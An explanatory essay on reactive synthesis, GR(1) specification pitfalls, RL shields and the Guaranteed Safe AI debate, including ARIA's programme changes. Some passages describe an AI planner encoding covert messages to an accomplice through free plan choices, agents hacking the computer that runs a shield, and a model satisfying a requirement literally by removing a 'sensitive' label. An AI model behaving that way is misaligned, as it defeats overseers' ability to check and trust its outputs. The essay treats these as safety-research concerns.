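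s + q·A,

which is less than v as long as q < (v − s) / A. With the earlier figures and A = 50 hours, the library stays worthwhile if fewer than about one plan in five needs an addition.

Adding a motion to a modular library leaves the old proofs intact. Computing the funnel for a new airplane motion takes about an hour. Adding the motion to a library of 40 also requires 81 checks to find which motions, including itself, can precede or follow it. However, Majumdar and Tedrake point out that a larger library takes longer to search during flight.

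Some additions rely on a programmer's judgment that they are safe. In Odersky and colleagues' system, library code may use the forbidden features if a programmer marks it as safe and takes responsibility for that claim. This is convenient, but the compiler doesn't check the mark, and the guarantee for every later program that uses the code depends on the mark being correct.

A planner can also improve a great deal without any additions to the language that restricts it. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave language models 360 new tasks in PDDL, a standard language that describes a planning problem by its permitted actions, starting state and goal. All the models used the same language, and the same validator checked every plan. GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205, and Google's Gemini 3.1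 Pro solved 245. The best conventional planner in the comparison solved 234. Several of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one had 1,729.

However, these tasks could not have shown an advantage from going outside the restriction, because each task lists all the permitted actions and a model gains nothing by generating a new one. A new manoeuvre might help an aircraft planner a lot, but it would need a new funnel.

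Better models may also reduce the time additions take. In SOTERIA, language models already help to write the sub-plans, which then go through repeated verification, and He and colleagues hope to extract new sub-plans automatically from policy documents and agents' experience. An addition can take less time than verifying a whole plan when most of the plan consists of parts already proved. If A fell from 50 hours to 5, the average time per plan would be 5.1 hours even if every new plan needed an addition, about half the time full verification takes.

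## Does the cost move into the specification?

Synthesizers, checkers and verified templates all start from a formal specification that someone has to write. One objection to synthesis is that it simply moves the work into writing that specification. A program determines what a system does after every possible sequence of inputs. A specification that allows only the intended behaviour has to determine the same things, and the engineer has to express them in temporal logic instead of a programming language. *Natural Synthesis* calls writing such specifications "notoriously difficult", and *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard* (Danso, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which even experts had trouble translating English requirements into LTL.

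Verification after the fact needs a specification too. A model checker can't check an arbiter without a formula, and it often needs assumptions about the clients as well. Synthesis therefore adds specification work only where it requires more of the specification than verification does.

### Filling the gaps

Suppose an engineer has written an arbiter and checks a single property, □(¬g₁ ∨ ¬g₂), which means "never grant both clients at once". If the arbiter passes, the engineer has learned something useful about a working device. A synthesizer given only this formula can return a circuit that never grants anything, because any system that satisfies the formula is acceptable. The engineer knew that an arbiter should grant requests and built it accordingly, without writing that requirement down.

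Ma'ayan and Maoz saw this happen when they followed 20 students who spent a semester building controllers with Spectra, a specification language and toolset based on GR(1). One team's cleaning robot had a counter for its tank. The specification did not require the counter to keep its value while the robot was not cleaning, so it changed throughout the run. A Java programmer doesn't have to state this requirement, because a variable keeps its value until the program assigns a new one. When the team added the missing rule, the specification became unrealizable, and they could not repair it.

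Verification would require some of this extra writing too. The engineer's unwritten requirements influence the arbiter, but nobody has proved that it meets them, and the engineer would have to write them down for a model checker to do so. Synthesis therefore adds writing only for requirements that a competent designer would have met anyway and that nobody would have bothered to prove.

Wrong assumptions also do more damage in synthesis. If a programmer writes a robot controller with a real room in mind, a false assumption in the later proof makes the proof worthless, but the robot may still behave sensibly. A synthesized controller can depend on the false assumption for everything it does. Maoz and Ringert at first assumed that when their Lego forklift turned, its distance sensor would be clear at the next step. The forklift drove into a corner, turned 90 degrees, faced another wall and stopped.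 They then assumed only that the sensor would eventually be clear after a turn, and the forklift turned once and waited for the obstacle to disappear. Their third version of the assumption did not apply when the forklift stopped or drove forward, so the forklift could no longer rely on it while standing still.

### Controllers that win by breaking assumptions

A GR(1) specification requires the system to meet its goals only if the assumptions hold, so the system can also satisfy the specification by making an assumption fail.

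Take an arbiter for a single client. The environment's signal a means that the bus is available, and the arbiter's signal g is a grant. The arbiter can also start a self-test, b, which makes the bus unavailable at the next step. The specification has four parts:

| Part | Environment | Arbiter |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | b → ○¬a | g → a |
| Infinitely often | a | g |

The engineer wants an arbiter that keeps issuing grants. But the arbiter can start a self-test at every step, which keeps the signal *a* false from the second step on. This violates the assumption □◇a, that *a* is true infinitely often, so the arbiter can satisfy the specification without ever issuing a grant.

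The GR(1) solver does nothing to avoid this outcome. Its innermost loop, which looks for states where the system can wait, doesn't distinguish between the environment leaving *a* off and the arbiter keeping it off. While *a* is off, starting another test and not starting one are equally good moves, and the tool may choose either.

Maoz and Ringert's forklift did the same thing in the laboratory. They had assumed that the station sensor would not change while the forklift stood still, and that the forklift would eventually leave a station if it moved forward. The synthesized controller drove forward at a station and, if it was still there at the next step, stopped forever. By the first assumption, the sensor then had to keep reporting a station, so the second assumption could not hold. They found the cause by having their tool label each transition with the reason for including it. That controller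 had only 80 states, and later ones were too large to inspect this way.

An obvious repair for the arbiter is to add the goal □◇¬b, "infinitely often, no self-test is starting". This has no effect, because the new goal also applies only if □◇a holds, and the arbiter can still make □◇a fail. Two other repairs work:

- Add a rule for every step, such as □(b → ○¬b), "never start two self-tests in a row". In the usual GR(1) game, the arbiter must obey such a rule for as long as the environment obeys its own.
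- Weaken the assumption to □◇(a ∨ b), "infinitely often, the bus is available or a self-test is starting". If the arbiter tests forever, this assumption holds, so the arbiter must issue grants and fails to.

Maoz and Ringert chose the second kind of repair and added exceptions to their assumption for when the forklift stops or drives backwards.

Uri Klein and Amir Pnueli called an environment well-separated if the system can't force it to violate its assumptions, and they proposed a modified GR(1) game to test for this. The game replaces the system's goals with one that is never true. The system can then win only by making an assumption fail, so a win shows that the environment is not well-separated. The test takes one more game on the same state space, a modest amount of computation. If the environment is not well-separated, the engineer has to find the assumption responsible and decide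 how to change it. Six of the ten teams in Ma'ayan and Maoz's study ran into this problem, often only after watching a controller misbehave for some time. For one team, Spectra produced a strategy of over 150 states to show how the system could force the violation, and the team found it "quite impossible to follow".

In 2019, Rupak Majumdar, Nir Piterman and Anne-Kathrin Schmuck proposed changing the synthesis algorithm instead, which they called environmentally friendly synthesis. The controller must always leave the environment a way to meet its recurrence assumptions. The arbiter may then start a self-test, but it can't follow a strategy of testing forever. The algorithm uses four nested loops instead of three, but its worst-case bound is of the same order. If only a controller that breaks the assumptions could satisfy a specification, the algorithm finds no controller. That is better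 than producing one that does nothing useful, but the engineer still has to repair the unrealizable specification.

### When no controller exists

A specification can also be unrealizable, leaving the synthesizer too little freedom rather than too much. Post hoc verification has no direct counterpart to this failure. When a program fails a check, the engineer has the program and a run that shows the error, but an unrealizable specification leaves no system to examine, and the cause may be a combination of lines that each look reasonable.

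One tool for this is the environment's winning strategy, called a counterstrategy. It can be described in a sentence for the small arbiter whose clients may withdraw requests, but for real specifications it can be huge. When Maoz and Ringert added a signal with which the lift motor confirms that it has finished, the specification became unrealizable, and the counterstrategy had 3,735 states. The program their tool generated for exploring it was too large to compile, so they worked through a text version by hand. They found that the environment could confirm the same lift twice, which set the record "cargo loaded" to true and then back to false. They fixed this by adding one condition to one assumption.

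Another tool is an unrealizable core, a set of guarantees that no system can meet together but that becomes realizable if any one of them is removed. The simplest way to find one is to try removing each guarantee in turn, leaving it out if the remaining ones are still unrealizable. This takes one realizability check per guarantee.

For the arbiter with withdrawn requests, a core consists of four of the five guarantees: never grant both clients at once, grant each client's requests, and never grant client 1 without a current request. The environment makes client 1 request until the arbiter grants client 2, then withdraws client 1's request. The arbiter can then never grant that last request. Reversing the clients' roles gives a second core, which instead includes the ban on unrequested grants to client 2. An engineer who lifts only the ban for client 1 therefore still has an unrealizable specification.

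One team of Ma'ayan and Maoz's students had a similar experience with a traffic junction. They saw from a core that cars might never get to drive if there was always fog, so they assumed that infinitely often there is no fog. The specification was still unrealizable because road works could also block the cars forever, so they added the same assumption about road works. It remained unrealizable because fog and road works could alternate, so that each was absent infinitely often but they were never both absent at the same time.

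Cores helped in that case because they were small. According to earlier research that Ma'ayan and Maoz cite, a core typically contains about 18% of the guarantees, which is five or six out of 30. But another team got a core of 14 statements spread over its whole specification, and each check took at least half an hour. The team went back to disabling paragraphs by hand and restoring them one by one.

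Adding assumptions until a controller exists is also risky. The synthesizer can't determine whether the students' assumptions about fog are true. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* warns that engineers may write assumptions to make a specification realizable rather than to describe the environment accurately.

That paper develops a method for repairing a specification after an assumption fails in use. Its example is again the arbiter that may not issue grants while a is off, but here the specification assumes □a, "a is always on". Then a turns off. An earlier repair method dropped both the assumption and the rule about grants, so the new arbiter could ignore a completely. The paper suggests keeping all the guarantees and replacing the assumption with either □((g₁ ∨ g₂) → a) or □◇a.

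The first repair has the kind of flaw described above. "If there is a grant, a is on" is logically equivalent to "if a is off, there is no grant", which is the arbiter's own rule, so the repair turns a requirement on the arbiter into an assumption about its environment. Suppose a stays off forever after a client makes a request. If the specification is read as an ordinary implication, the arbiter can satisfy it only by issuing a grant anyway, which makes the assumption false. The second repair is much better, since only the environment controls a. The researchers report that their method found repairs that preserved every original guarantee in their case studies, but this example shows that counting the surviving guarantees is not enough to judge a repair.

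### A semester of writing specifications

Ma'ayan and Maoz's study is the best available account of the process from the first line of a specification to a running controller. The student participants were experienced programmers with no background in formal methods, and over half had jobs in industry. After a four-week introduction, they worked in pairs for nine weeks on controllers for robots and a traffic junction. Ma'ayan and Maoz analysed 2,809 messages and 599 committed versions of 88 specifications, about seven versions each.

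| Task | Median lines | Median assumptions | Median guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot travelling between two points | 47 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Cleaning robot | 181 | 6 | 29 |
| Traffic junction | 200.5 | 17 | 30 |

These specifications are short, but they took a lot of debugging. Twelve percent of the committed specifications were unrealizable, and about a tenth of all discussions concerned unrealizability. Some teams began adding one guarantee at a time and checking realizability after each, much as programmers run tests after each change.

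Every team also found bugs in specifications that were realizable and well-separated and that the team had believed were correct. One team had entered some of its robot's duties as assumptions instead of guarantees, and neither check detected the mistake. To find such errors, the students wrote simulated environments and ran the controllers in them. One team reported that some problems appeared only once in many runs, so it built further features on a specification that was already wrong. The students therefore still needed testing to debug their specifications, although correctness by construction was supposed to make testing unnecessary. The tests were informative only if the simulated environment satisfied all the assumptions.

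The students saw advantages too. Several teams said that synthesis made them think about all cases at the start, which improved the result. One estimated that 20 to 30 lines could replace hundreds of lines of ordinary code. Another thought that synthesis suited the junction well, because almost every guarantee there depended on the environment, but that the robots would have been much easier to handle with ordinary programming.

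These are impressions, and the study had no group that wrote the same controllers in Java and verified them afterwards. It shows that the extra work is substantial for people new to the method, but not whether it exceeds the work of coding and proving. Experience might reduce the extra work considerably. Maoz and Ringert, who know GR(1) well, still struggled with large counterstrategies, but they found temporal patterns very helpful. They used one pattern, "p leads to q", for five of the seven assumptions for their first forklift. Several student teams didn't understand the patterns well enough to use them.

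### Translating from English

Language models could take over part of the writing through autoformalization, the automatic translation of natural-language requirements into a formal specification. *Natural Synthesis* describes 57 specifications from the synthesis competition in English, has Gemini 3.1 Pro translate the descriptions back into formulas, and uses an automatic tool to compare each translation with the original.

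| Result | Specifications out of 57, mean of three runs |
|---|---|
| Proved equivalent to the original | 9.3 |
| Proved different | 8.7 |
| Syntax still wrong after three attempts | 12.7 |
| Comparison unfinished after 30 minutes | 26.3 |

About half of the translations that the tool could compare were equivalent. A different formula isn't necessarily wrong, since English can be ambiguous and the model may have used a stricter reading. The many unfinished comparisons are also a problem, because they show that the tool often couldn't determine whether a translation matched even when a correct formula was available, and an engineer who needs a translation doesn't have one.

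The researchers also had the model design a circuit from each translation. On average, 33.7 circuits passed a check against the translated specification, but only 25.7 passed against both the translation and the original. For the other eight, almost a quarter of those that passed the first check, an engineer with only the translation would have had a valid proof of correctness for a circuit that was not shown to meet the original requirements.

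When the model designed circuits directly from the English text, slightly more of them satisfied the original specification, 31.7 compared with 30.0. The formal specification therefore did not help the model find a design, but the engineer still needs it to check the design against.

The test favoured the model in one respect, because the English descriptions came from people who could see the finished formulas. An engineer at the start of a project may not have thought of every case, and no translation can recover a requirement that the description leaves out.

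Danso and colleagues tested older models, from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.5 Flash, on individual English sentences. On average, only 24% of the formulas were equivalent to the correct ones. The best models reached just over 61% when they wrote each formula as a Python data structure. Current models probably do better. The most common error in the study was giving a temporal operator the wrong scope. For example, the arbiter's □(r₁ → ◇g₁) could become □r₁ → ◇g₁, "if client 1 requests at every step, it gets a grant at some point". This is valid LTL and looks almost the same, but an arbiter can satisfy it without ever giving a grant to any client that at some point stops requesting.

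### Learning from examples

An alternative is to infer the specification from recorded behaviour. The tool in *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* takes runs labelled as good or bad and searches for a small GR(1) formula that separates them, starting with few parts and adding more if no formula works. It keeps assumptions and guarantees separate, so it avoids the mistake of a more general tool, which required the system to turn on a request signal that only the environment controls.

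The tool found a formula for all 60 benchmarks whose original specifications were in GR(1), and for 38 of 60 others. All 98 formulas were realizable, but a realizable formula can still be wrong. Each formula had to fit 20 good and 20 bad runs, each six steps long. Even with ten signals, there are 2⁶⁰ possible sequences of six states, about 10¹⁸, so many different formulas fit the same 40 examples. The paper does not report how many of the formulas were equivalent to the originals. The researchers also generated the runs from existing specifications. In practice, someone would have to collect the runs and decide which were good, which is a way of specifying the system by example.

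In *Verified LLM-Driven Synthesis for Concept Design*, Cunha (2026) combined a formal requirement with examples. He used GPT-5.5 to write the rules that connect ready-made software components, and a model checker to look for violations within a limited number of steps and objects. One application has a "dead" queue for messages that could not be processed. People often copy this queue to less protected storage, so the formal requirement was that no dead message may be labelled as sensitive.

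GPT-5.5 produced a design that passed the check. When a sensitive message failed, the design removed the "sensitive" label and put the message in the queue. This met the requirement but did not protect the message, which a human developer would probably have understood to be the aim. The model did not reliably infer that aim, although it was trained on a great deal of text about such systems.

Cunha then added scenarios, which are short sequences of actions marked as allowed or forbidden. One scenario forbade a message already labelled as sensitive from failing, and another allowed a dead message to be retried after someone labelled it sensitive. With these two, the model produced the intended design at its first attempt. Over 12 design variants, with three runs each, Cunha compared scenarios with instructions in English:

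| Guidance | Variants where all three runs gave the intended design |
|---|---|
| English instructions, first version | 8 of 12 |
| English instructions, after one revision | 11 of 12 |
| Hand-written scenarios, first version | 10 of 12 |
| Hand-written scenarios, after one revision | 12 of 12 |
| 10 scenarios proposed by the model | 5 of 12 |
| 20 scenarios proposed by the model | 9 of 12 |

In the last two rows, the user only had to classify the model's scenarios as desirable or undesirable. This is much easier than writing formulas, but it works only if the model generates the right scenarios. Missing scenarios caused 26 failures in the 72 runs of this kind. In other runs, the model fitted the examples too closely. Given a scenario with two dead messages, it wrote a rule that applied only when there were exactly two.

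Cunha designed the variants himself and knew which designs he wanted, so he could recognize the wrong ones. Someone still exploring what an application should do would find this harder. But the result suggests a useful division of labour where a person judges concrete cases and the computer turns those judgments into checkable constraints, though the person still has to judge enough of the right cases.

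### Sharing a specification

How much work moves into the specification depends on what the engineer would otherwise have done. Verification would have required formulas and assumptions anyway. Synthesis adds the work of filling gaps in the specification, preventing controllers from exploiting assumptions, and restoring realizability, but the engineer no longer has to write the program or prove it correct. For a single simple robot, synthesis may well add more work than it saves, as one of the student teams suspected. This can change when many systems share a specification.

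Synthesis can reuse specifications across device drivers, the programs through which an operating system controls hardware such as a network card. A driver depends on both the device and the operating system, so 20 devices and 5 operating systems need 100 drivers. Leonid Ryzhyk and colleagues built a tool, Termite, that synthesizes drivers from separate specifications of the device and the operating system's interface. In principle, 25 specifications could replace 100 hand-written drivers. When they presented Termite in 2009, they generated drivers for Linux and FreeBSD from the same device specification.

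If a specification takes s hours and a hand-written driver takes d hours, then for n devices and m operating systems, writing specifications takes less time when

(n + m)·s < n·m·d, or s/d < n·m / (n + m).

For 20 devices and 5 operating systems, the limit is just under four times as long to write each specification as to write a driver. For one device and one operating system, it is just under half as long. These limits ignore the time spent verifying the hand-written drivers, which would favour synthesis further, and any time people spend on the synthesized drivers.

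Writing the specification still takes effort. Ma'ayan and Maoz summarize three lessons that Ryzhyk and Adam Walker drew from developing Termite: specifications need to be reusable, engineers need to develop them in small steps so they can debug them, and synthesis does not replace human expertise. Accordingly, the second version of the tool, from 2014, let developers write parts of a driver by hand and helped them debug the specifications.

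Reuse also spreads mistakes. If the specification of a network card omits a delay that the hardware needs, every driver generated from it can have the same fault, whereas some people writing drivers by hand might have discovered in testing that the delay was needed. But correcting the specification once and regenerating the drivers repairs all of them. A widely used specification is also tested more than one written for a single controller, because each new driver tests it again.

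## Would synthesis keep pace with more capable AI systems?

An engineer who specifies an arbiter or a device driver can list every signal that matters. In 2024, seventeen researchers proposed formal guarantees for AI systems that drive cars, screen DNA sequences or give medical advice, where such a list is much harder to write. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, build each guarantee from three components:

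- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, for instance by limiting the probability of an accident.
- A verifier supplies a proof, or a reliable bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model predicts.

For an AI system that schedules power stations, the world model might predict the load on each line, and the specification might limit the chance of an overload to one in a million per day. The verifier would have to prove that a proposed schedule stays within that limit. The world model has the same role as the environment assumptions in reactive synthesis, so the guarantee no longer holds if the model is wrong.

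The proposal leaves open how developers build the AI system itself, so they could use synthesis. The system can produce a plan or a small controller together with a proof, as language models do in SOTERIA, or it can stay in control while a synthesized component blocks its unsafe actions. In both cases, the guarantee covers what reaches the outside world, and nobody has to verify the neural network.

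Sanjit Seshia, one of Dalrymple's coauthors, had gone further in earlier work with other colleagues. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, Seshia and his earlier collaborators proposed that engineers use formal methods while designing and training the learned components, and connect their proofs with run-time monitoring. The system, including its learned parts, would then be trustworthy by construction.

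*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is a proposal, and its eight examples, from translating C programs into Rust to stabilizing the climate, are sketches of possible systems. Components that block unsafe actions, called shields, already exist.

### How a shield works

Shields first appeared in 2015 in work by Roderick Bloem and colleagues on safety games, according to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025). *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), by Alshiekh and colleagues, then applied them to reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns from rewards by trial and error and, without protection, can make damaging errors.

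Engineers build and use a shield in three steps:

1. They make an abstract model of the environment that keeps only the features relevant to safety.
2. A solver treats this model as a safety game and computes the winning region, the set of states from which the system can stay safe forever.
3. At each step, the shield lets the learned controller take any action that is sure to keep the state in the winning region, and blocks all others.

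Suppose a vehicle is moving along a track towards a wall. Its speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3. At each step the controller can change the speed by one or leave it alone, and the vehicle then moves a number of squares equal to its speed. The track is slippery, so whenever the vehicle moves, the environment may move it one square further. The abstract model records only the speed and the number of free squares ahead.

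The solver starts with every state in which the vehicle has not hit the wall. In the first round it removes the states where the vehicle may crash at the next step even if it brakes. These are the states with speed 2 and fewer than 2 free squares, or speed 3 and fewer than 3. Braking from speed 3 with 3 or 4 free squares can leave the vehicle at speed 2 with fewer than 2, so the second round removes those states too. The third round removes nothing. In the winning region, the vehicle has at least 2 free squares at speed 2 and at least 5 at speed 3. At lower speeds it can stop at once, so any distance is safe.

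Now the vehicle is at speed 2 with six free squares, and the learned controller tries to accelerate. At speed 3 the vehicle would move at most four squares, so it would not crash at this step. But it might have only two free squares left when it needs five. The shield blocks the acceleration and lets the controller keep its speed or brake.

If the track has at most 100 free squares, this game has 404 states, whether the controller is a network with a thousand parameters or a trillion, because the solver doesn't use the network. But the solver must handle everything in the abstract model, so adding a second vehicle with its own speed and distance raises the number of states to about 163,000, and adding a third raises it to about 66 million.

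*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* also emphasizes that the shield does not depend on the learning algorithm. In all the experiments, the shielded agents performed at least as well as the unshielded ones, and in most cases the shield improved learning. The main drawback is that someone has to supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe.

### Shields for uncertain environments

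Many environments offer no completely safe action. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore also use Markov decision processes, models that give the probability of each next state after each action. For an action a in state s, their tool computes

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · r(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′, and r(s′) is the lowest probability of an accident that any later behaviour can achieve from s′. The shield allows the action if its risk is at most a chosen threshold δ. If every action exceeds the threshold, it allows only the least risky.

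They tested their shields in small grid worlds and averaged the results over five training runs. In one world, the agent had to reach a goal near lava, on tiles where it slipped north or south with probability 0.1. With δ set to 0.01 or 0.001, the shielded agent earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell into the lava. The unshielded agent also learned to reach the goal reasonably well, but fell in throughout training.

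In the other world, an adversary could catch the agent. The shield had a threshold of 0 and assumed worst-case behavior from the adversary. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the adversary, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid it effectively.

The threshold limits the risk of each action, assuming the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards, but it doesn't limit the risk of a whole run. For example, an agent might walk along a cliff path where each step carries a 1% chance of falling, and where it could always leave the path without further risk. A shield with δ = 0.01 allows every step. After 100 steps, the chance that the agent has fallen is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A threshold of 0 avoids this problem, but only where the model contains a strategy with no risk.

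These experiments also left out the hardest part of the work, which is building an accurate formal model of the environment. Pranger and Könighofer generated the model automatically from the program that defines the grid world, so the two agreed exactly. No such program exists for a street or a hospital. Their tool also stores every state separately, which restricts it to small state spaces. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) reports more efficient synthesis when the model can be split into connected parts, though it likewise concludes that shields need to scale better.

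### Finding and checking plans

A shield doesn't require more work for a larger network, but more capable AI systems will probably take on longer tasks in less orderly environments, which could increase other parts of the work.

Harder tasks need a longer search for a plan, but language models have also become much better planners, as Corrêa and colleagues' tests showed.

The time it takes to check side conditions depends on the plan, not on the planner's intelligence. If a validator goes through a plan one step at a time, a plan ten times as long takes about ten times as long to check. The time needed for model checking can grow much faster, and model checking already timed out on some of the language models' circuits in *Natural Synthesis*. Capable models can reduce this time by writing proofs, as their rising scores on DafnyBench suggest.

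In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann puts her hope for physical systems in neural certificates. These are learned Lyapunov functions, quantities that fall at every step as a system settles. If each step halves x, for example, then x² is a Lyapunov function because it falls to a quarter of its value. When nobody can find such a formula, a neural network may be able to learn a suitable function, and a checker then confirms that its value always falls. Ammann expects this check to take far less computation than finding the function. But if the controller is also a neural network, the checker has to account for that network's output in every state, so the network's size again affects how much computation the check takes.

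A planner that tries to deceive its users would require additional checks. Suppose a plan contains 20 yes-or-no choices, and every combination meets the specification. The planner could use them to encode any of about a million messages to an accomplice. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal by one of its co-authors, suggests demanding a proof that the plan is the only one that meets the specification. The planner could then convey at most one bit, by answering or declining to answer. But such a proof has to rule out every other plan, which may take far more work than checking one. Checking would then take more work because people trust the planner less.

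A shield also doesn't protect against an agent that can break into the computer running the shield. As AI systems get better at hacking, engineers will have to do more to secure the shield and every channel through which those systems can act.

### Template libraries

A better planner may propose motions or procedures that no verified template covers. Corrêa and colleagues' tests couldn't show how often this happens. Shields make the problem less serious. *Towards Responsible AI* describes shields built from the most permissive winning strategy, which allows every action that keeps the game in the winning region. On the track above, a poor driver and an excellent one can use the same shield, and nobody has to extend it when the driver improves. This shield excludes only actions that are unsafe in the model, while a template library may also exclude safe actions that nobody has yet proved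 safe.

The designer has to extend the shield when the AI system starts to use something the environment model leaves out, such as a trailer or a junction with another track. Some of the work of building a larger library therefore shifts to expanding the environment model.

### Specifications under pressure

Greater capability probably makes specifications harder to write. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people often replace a vague idea such as "harm" with something measurable. The measure may track harm well in ordinary situations, but a system that optimizes strongly for a good score can find situations where it no longer does. They conclude that a specification may have to be very accurate if the system that must satisfy it is good at planning.

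Exploiting the bad specifications in the earlier examples did not require much intelligence. A GR(1) solver can exploit a faulty assumption because it considers every move in the game. A capable AI system acting in the world can also exploit things outside the game, which the solver can't. Dalrymple and colleagues' conclusion is therefore plausible, but they don't measure how much more precise a specification has to be when a better planner uses it.

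AI could also help write specifications by proposing them, criticizing them, and finding cases where two candidates differ. Language models can already draft formulas and scenarios, but they still mistranslate many requirements and overlook important scenarios.

Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will need to understand and audit. A team that can review ten specifications a week can't oversee AI agents that need a thousand new ones, even if the proofs take no time. The team could manage if most of the agents' work used a few shared specifications, so tools that encourage reuse may help more than tools that write new formulas quickly.

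### Modelling the environment

Errors in the world model become more serious as tasks get longer. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a system that provably meets its specification for n steps according to the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the system will meet the specification in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

| Steps, n | Lower bound if ε = 0.001 | Lower bound if ε = 0.000001 |
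|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 99.0% |

For a task ten times as long, the model's error rate must be about ten times lower to keep the same guarantee. A wrong prediction doesn't always lead to harm, so the true probability of success may be much higher than the guaranteed one, but the proof doesn't establish that. AI systems can also make a model out of date by changing the environment. For instance, human drivers might learn to drive more aggressively around cautious autonomous cars.

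Engineers can avoid relying on long predictions if a simple backup controller is available. In this arrangement, called a simplex architecture, a capable controller may act as long as the next few steps leave the system in a state from which the backup can recover. On the slippery track, the backup would brake to a stop. The arrangement works less well for actions that nobody can undo, such as an AI system sending someone a harmful message.

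Another response is to build the uncertainty into the model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines shields for a set of possible transition rules. The shield must always leave the agent an allowed action, whichever rules turn out to be true. A larger set covers more possibilities but usually leaves the agent fewer choices, and a large enough set may rule out every useful action.

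Data can replace some of the modelling. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) starts with an assumed safe region and enlarges it as data arrive. It uses one batch of data to propose each enlargement and another to certify it. The method works with any learning algorithm but assumes that the environment has a special mathematical structure.

### Critics and defenders

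*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes Andrew Dickson more than any other critic. His main objection is that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world where accidents happen. Engineers verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander, but the proof covered only whether the program would run as designed, not whether the landing would succeed or a transistor would fail.

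Dickson thinks the gap is even wider for the AI risks that worry people most. Proving that a DNA synthesizer can't produce anything harmful would require a model of how its products affect the human body, and proving that a chatbot never misinforms would require a definition of misinformation and a model of its readers. He accepts that AI may help prove theorems, but the model and the specification have to come first. If only a superintelligent system could supply them, they would come too late to protect anyone from that system.

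*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be cautious instead of exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the actual temperature. Engineers can also monitor the system and switch to a backup when observations contradict the model. Its example is a table-tennis robot trained in simulation. The robot's developers found the contact between the soft rubber and the ball hard to model, but an approximation with three extra springs was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. The example shows that a simple model can be useful, but not that it can support a guarantee, since the approximation had no certified limit on its error.

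The two sides also disagree about DNA. According to the reply, Dickson believes that predicting a virus's effects would require simulating a whole body in molecular detail. The reply instead proposes checking each protein of the virus against each protein on the surface of human cells. If none of these pairs would let the virus enter a cell, the virus can't infect a person. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies.

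This narrows the problem a good deal, but the specification also covers less. Dalrymple and colleagues wanted to reject sequences that could help produce toxic chemicals as well as pathogens, and a toxin can harm someone without any virus entering a cell. The reply also concedes that the larger biological defence system it describes is beyond current capabilities.

The defenders now claim less than the original proposal did. The reply says that the approach suits domains that are scientifically well understood and not dominated by chaos, such as power grids and supply chains. It excludes chatbots and problems that depend on the actions of individual people. But the original examples included household robots that ensure nobody comes to harm and an agent that gives medical advice.

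Existing systems support parts of both arguments. Majumdar and Tedrake's approximate model was good enough to guide a real airplane past obstacles, but the airplane clipped a pole because the proof left out a physical limit. The verified software on line 14 of the Paris Métro has an excellent record, but it runs on a railway, where engineers design most of the environment as well as the controller.

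SOTERIA shows that Dickson's doubts don't apply to every social setting. An airline's refund policy is already a set of written rules, so a checker can enforce it on an AI agent's tool calls. The guarantee doesn't cover what the agent tells the customer, which is the kind of behaviour Dickson says nobody can specify.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that good world models are possible. Many scenarios in which people lose control of AI involve a system that reliably carries out complicated plans. If it can do that, they reason, the world must be predictable enough to model. However, the system's predictions might exist only inside a network that nobody can audit. It might also succeed by correcting its mistakes along the way, which doesn't require a model that is accurate for a thousand steps.

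### Safeguarded AI changes course

Safeguarded AI, the programme that Ammann now directs, could have provided the largest test of these ideas. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run it since mid-2024 with £59 million. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, planned to develop tools for formal modelling, train AI systems to use them, and demonstrate the results in real applications.

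ARIA has since changed two of these three parts. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he stopped the search for a team to train specialized AI systems because he expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the abilities needed soon. ARIA moved the £18 million reserved for this work to the modelling tools.

The applications changed more. In April 2025, nine research teams were to develop quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency has since cancelled the planned second round for cyber-physical applications, in which software interacts with physical processes, but the first-round projects will finish. One of those teams, which works on pharmaceutical supply chains, interviewed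 more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of their processes, and is now working with companies to build and test applications.

ARIA has instead put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, which will test whether AI can help prove production-grade software and hardware secure. Their targets include systems that contain AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. ARIA says it made the change because frontier AI advanced faster than expected and the need is most urgent in cybersecurity. It does not cite difficulty in modelling physical systems as a reason, so the decision doesn't prove Dickson right. But the programme will now produce less evidence on the question that divides him from the defenders.

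Software is an easier place to start because a programming language can have exact rules, although the hardware underneath still needs a model. Ammann cites as a precedent a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter. One of these components was the seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system. Proving such software correct has historically scaled poorly with its size, and the new projects are meant to find out whether AI can change that.

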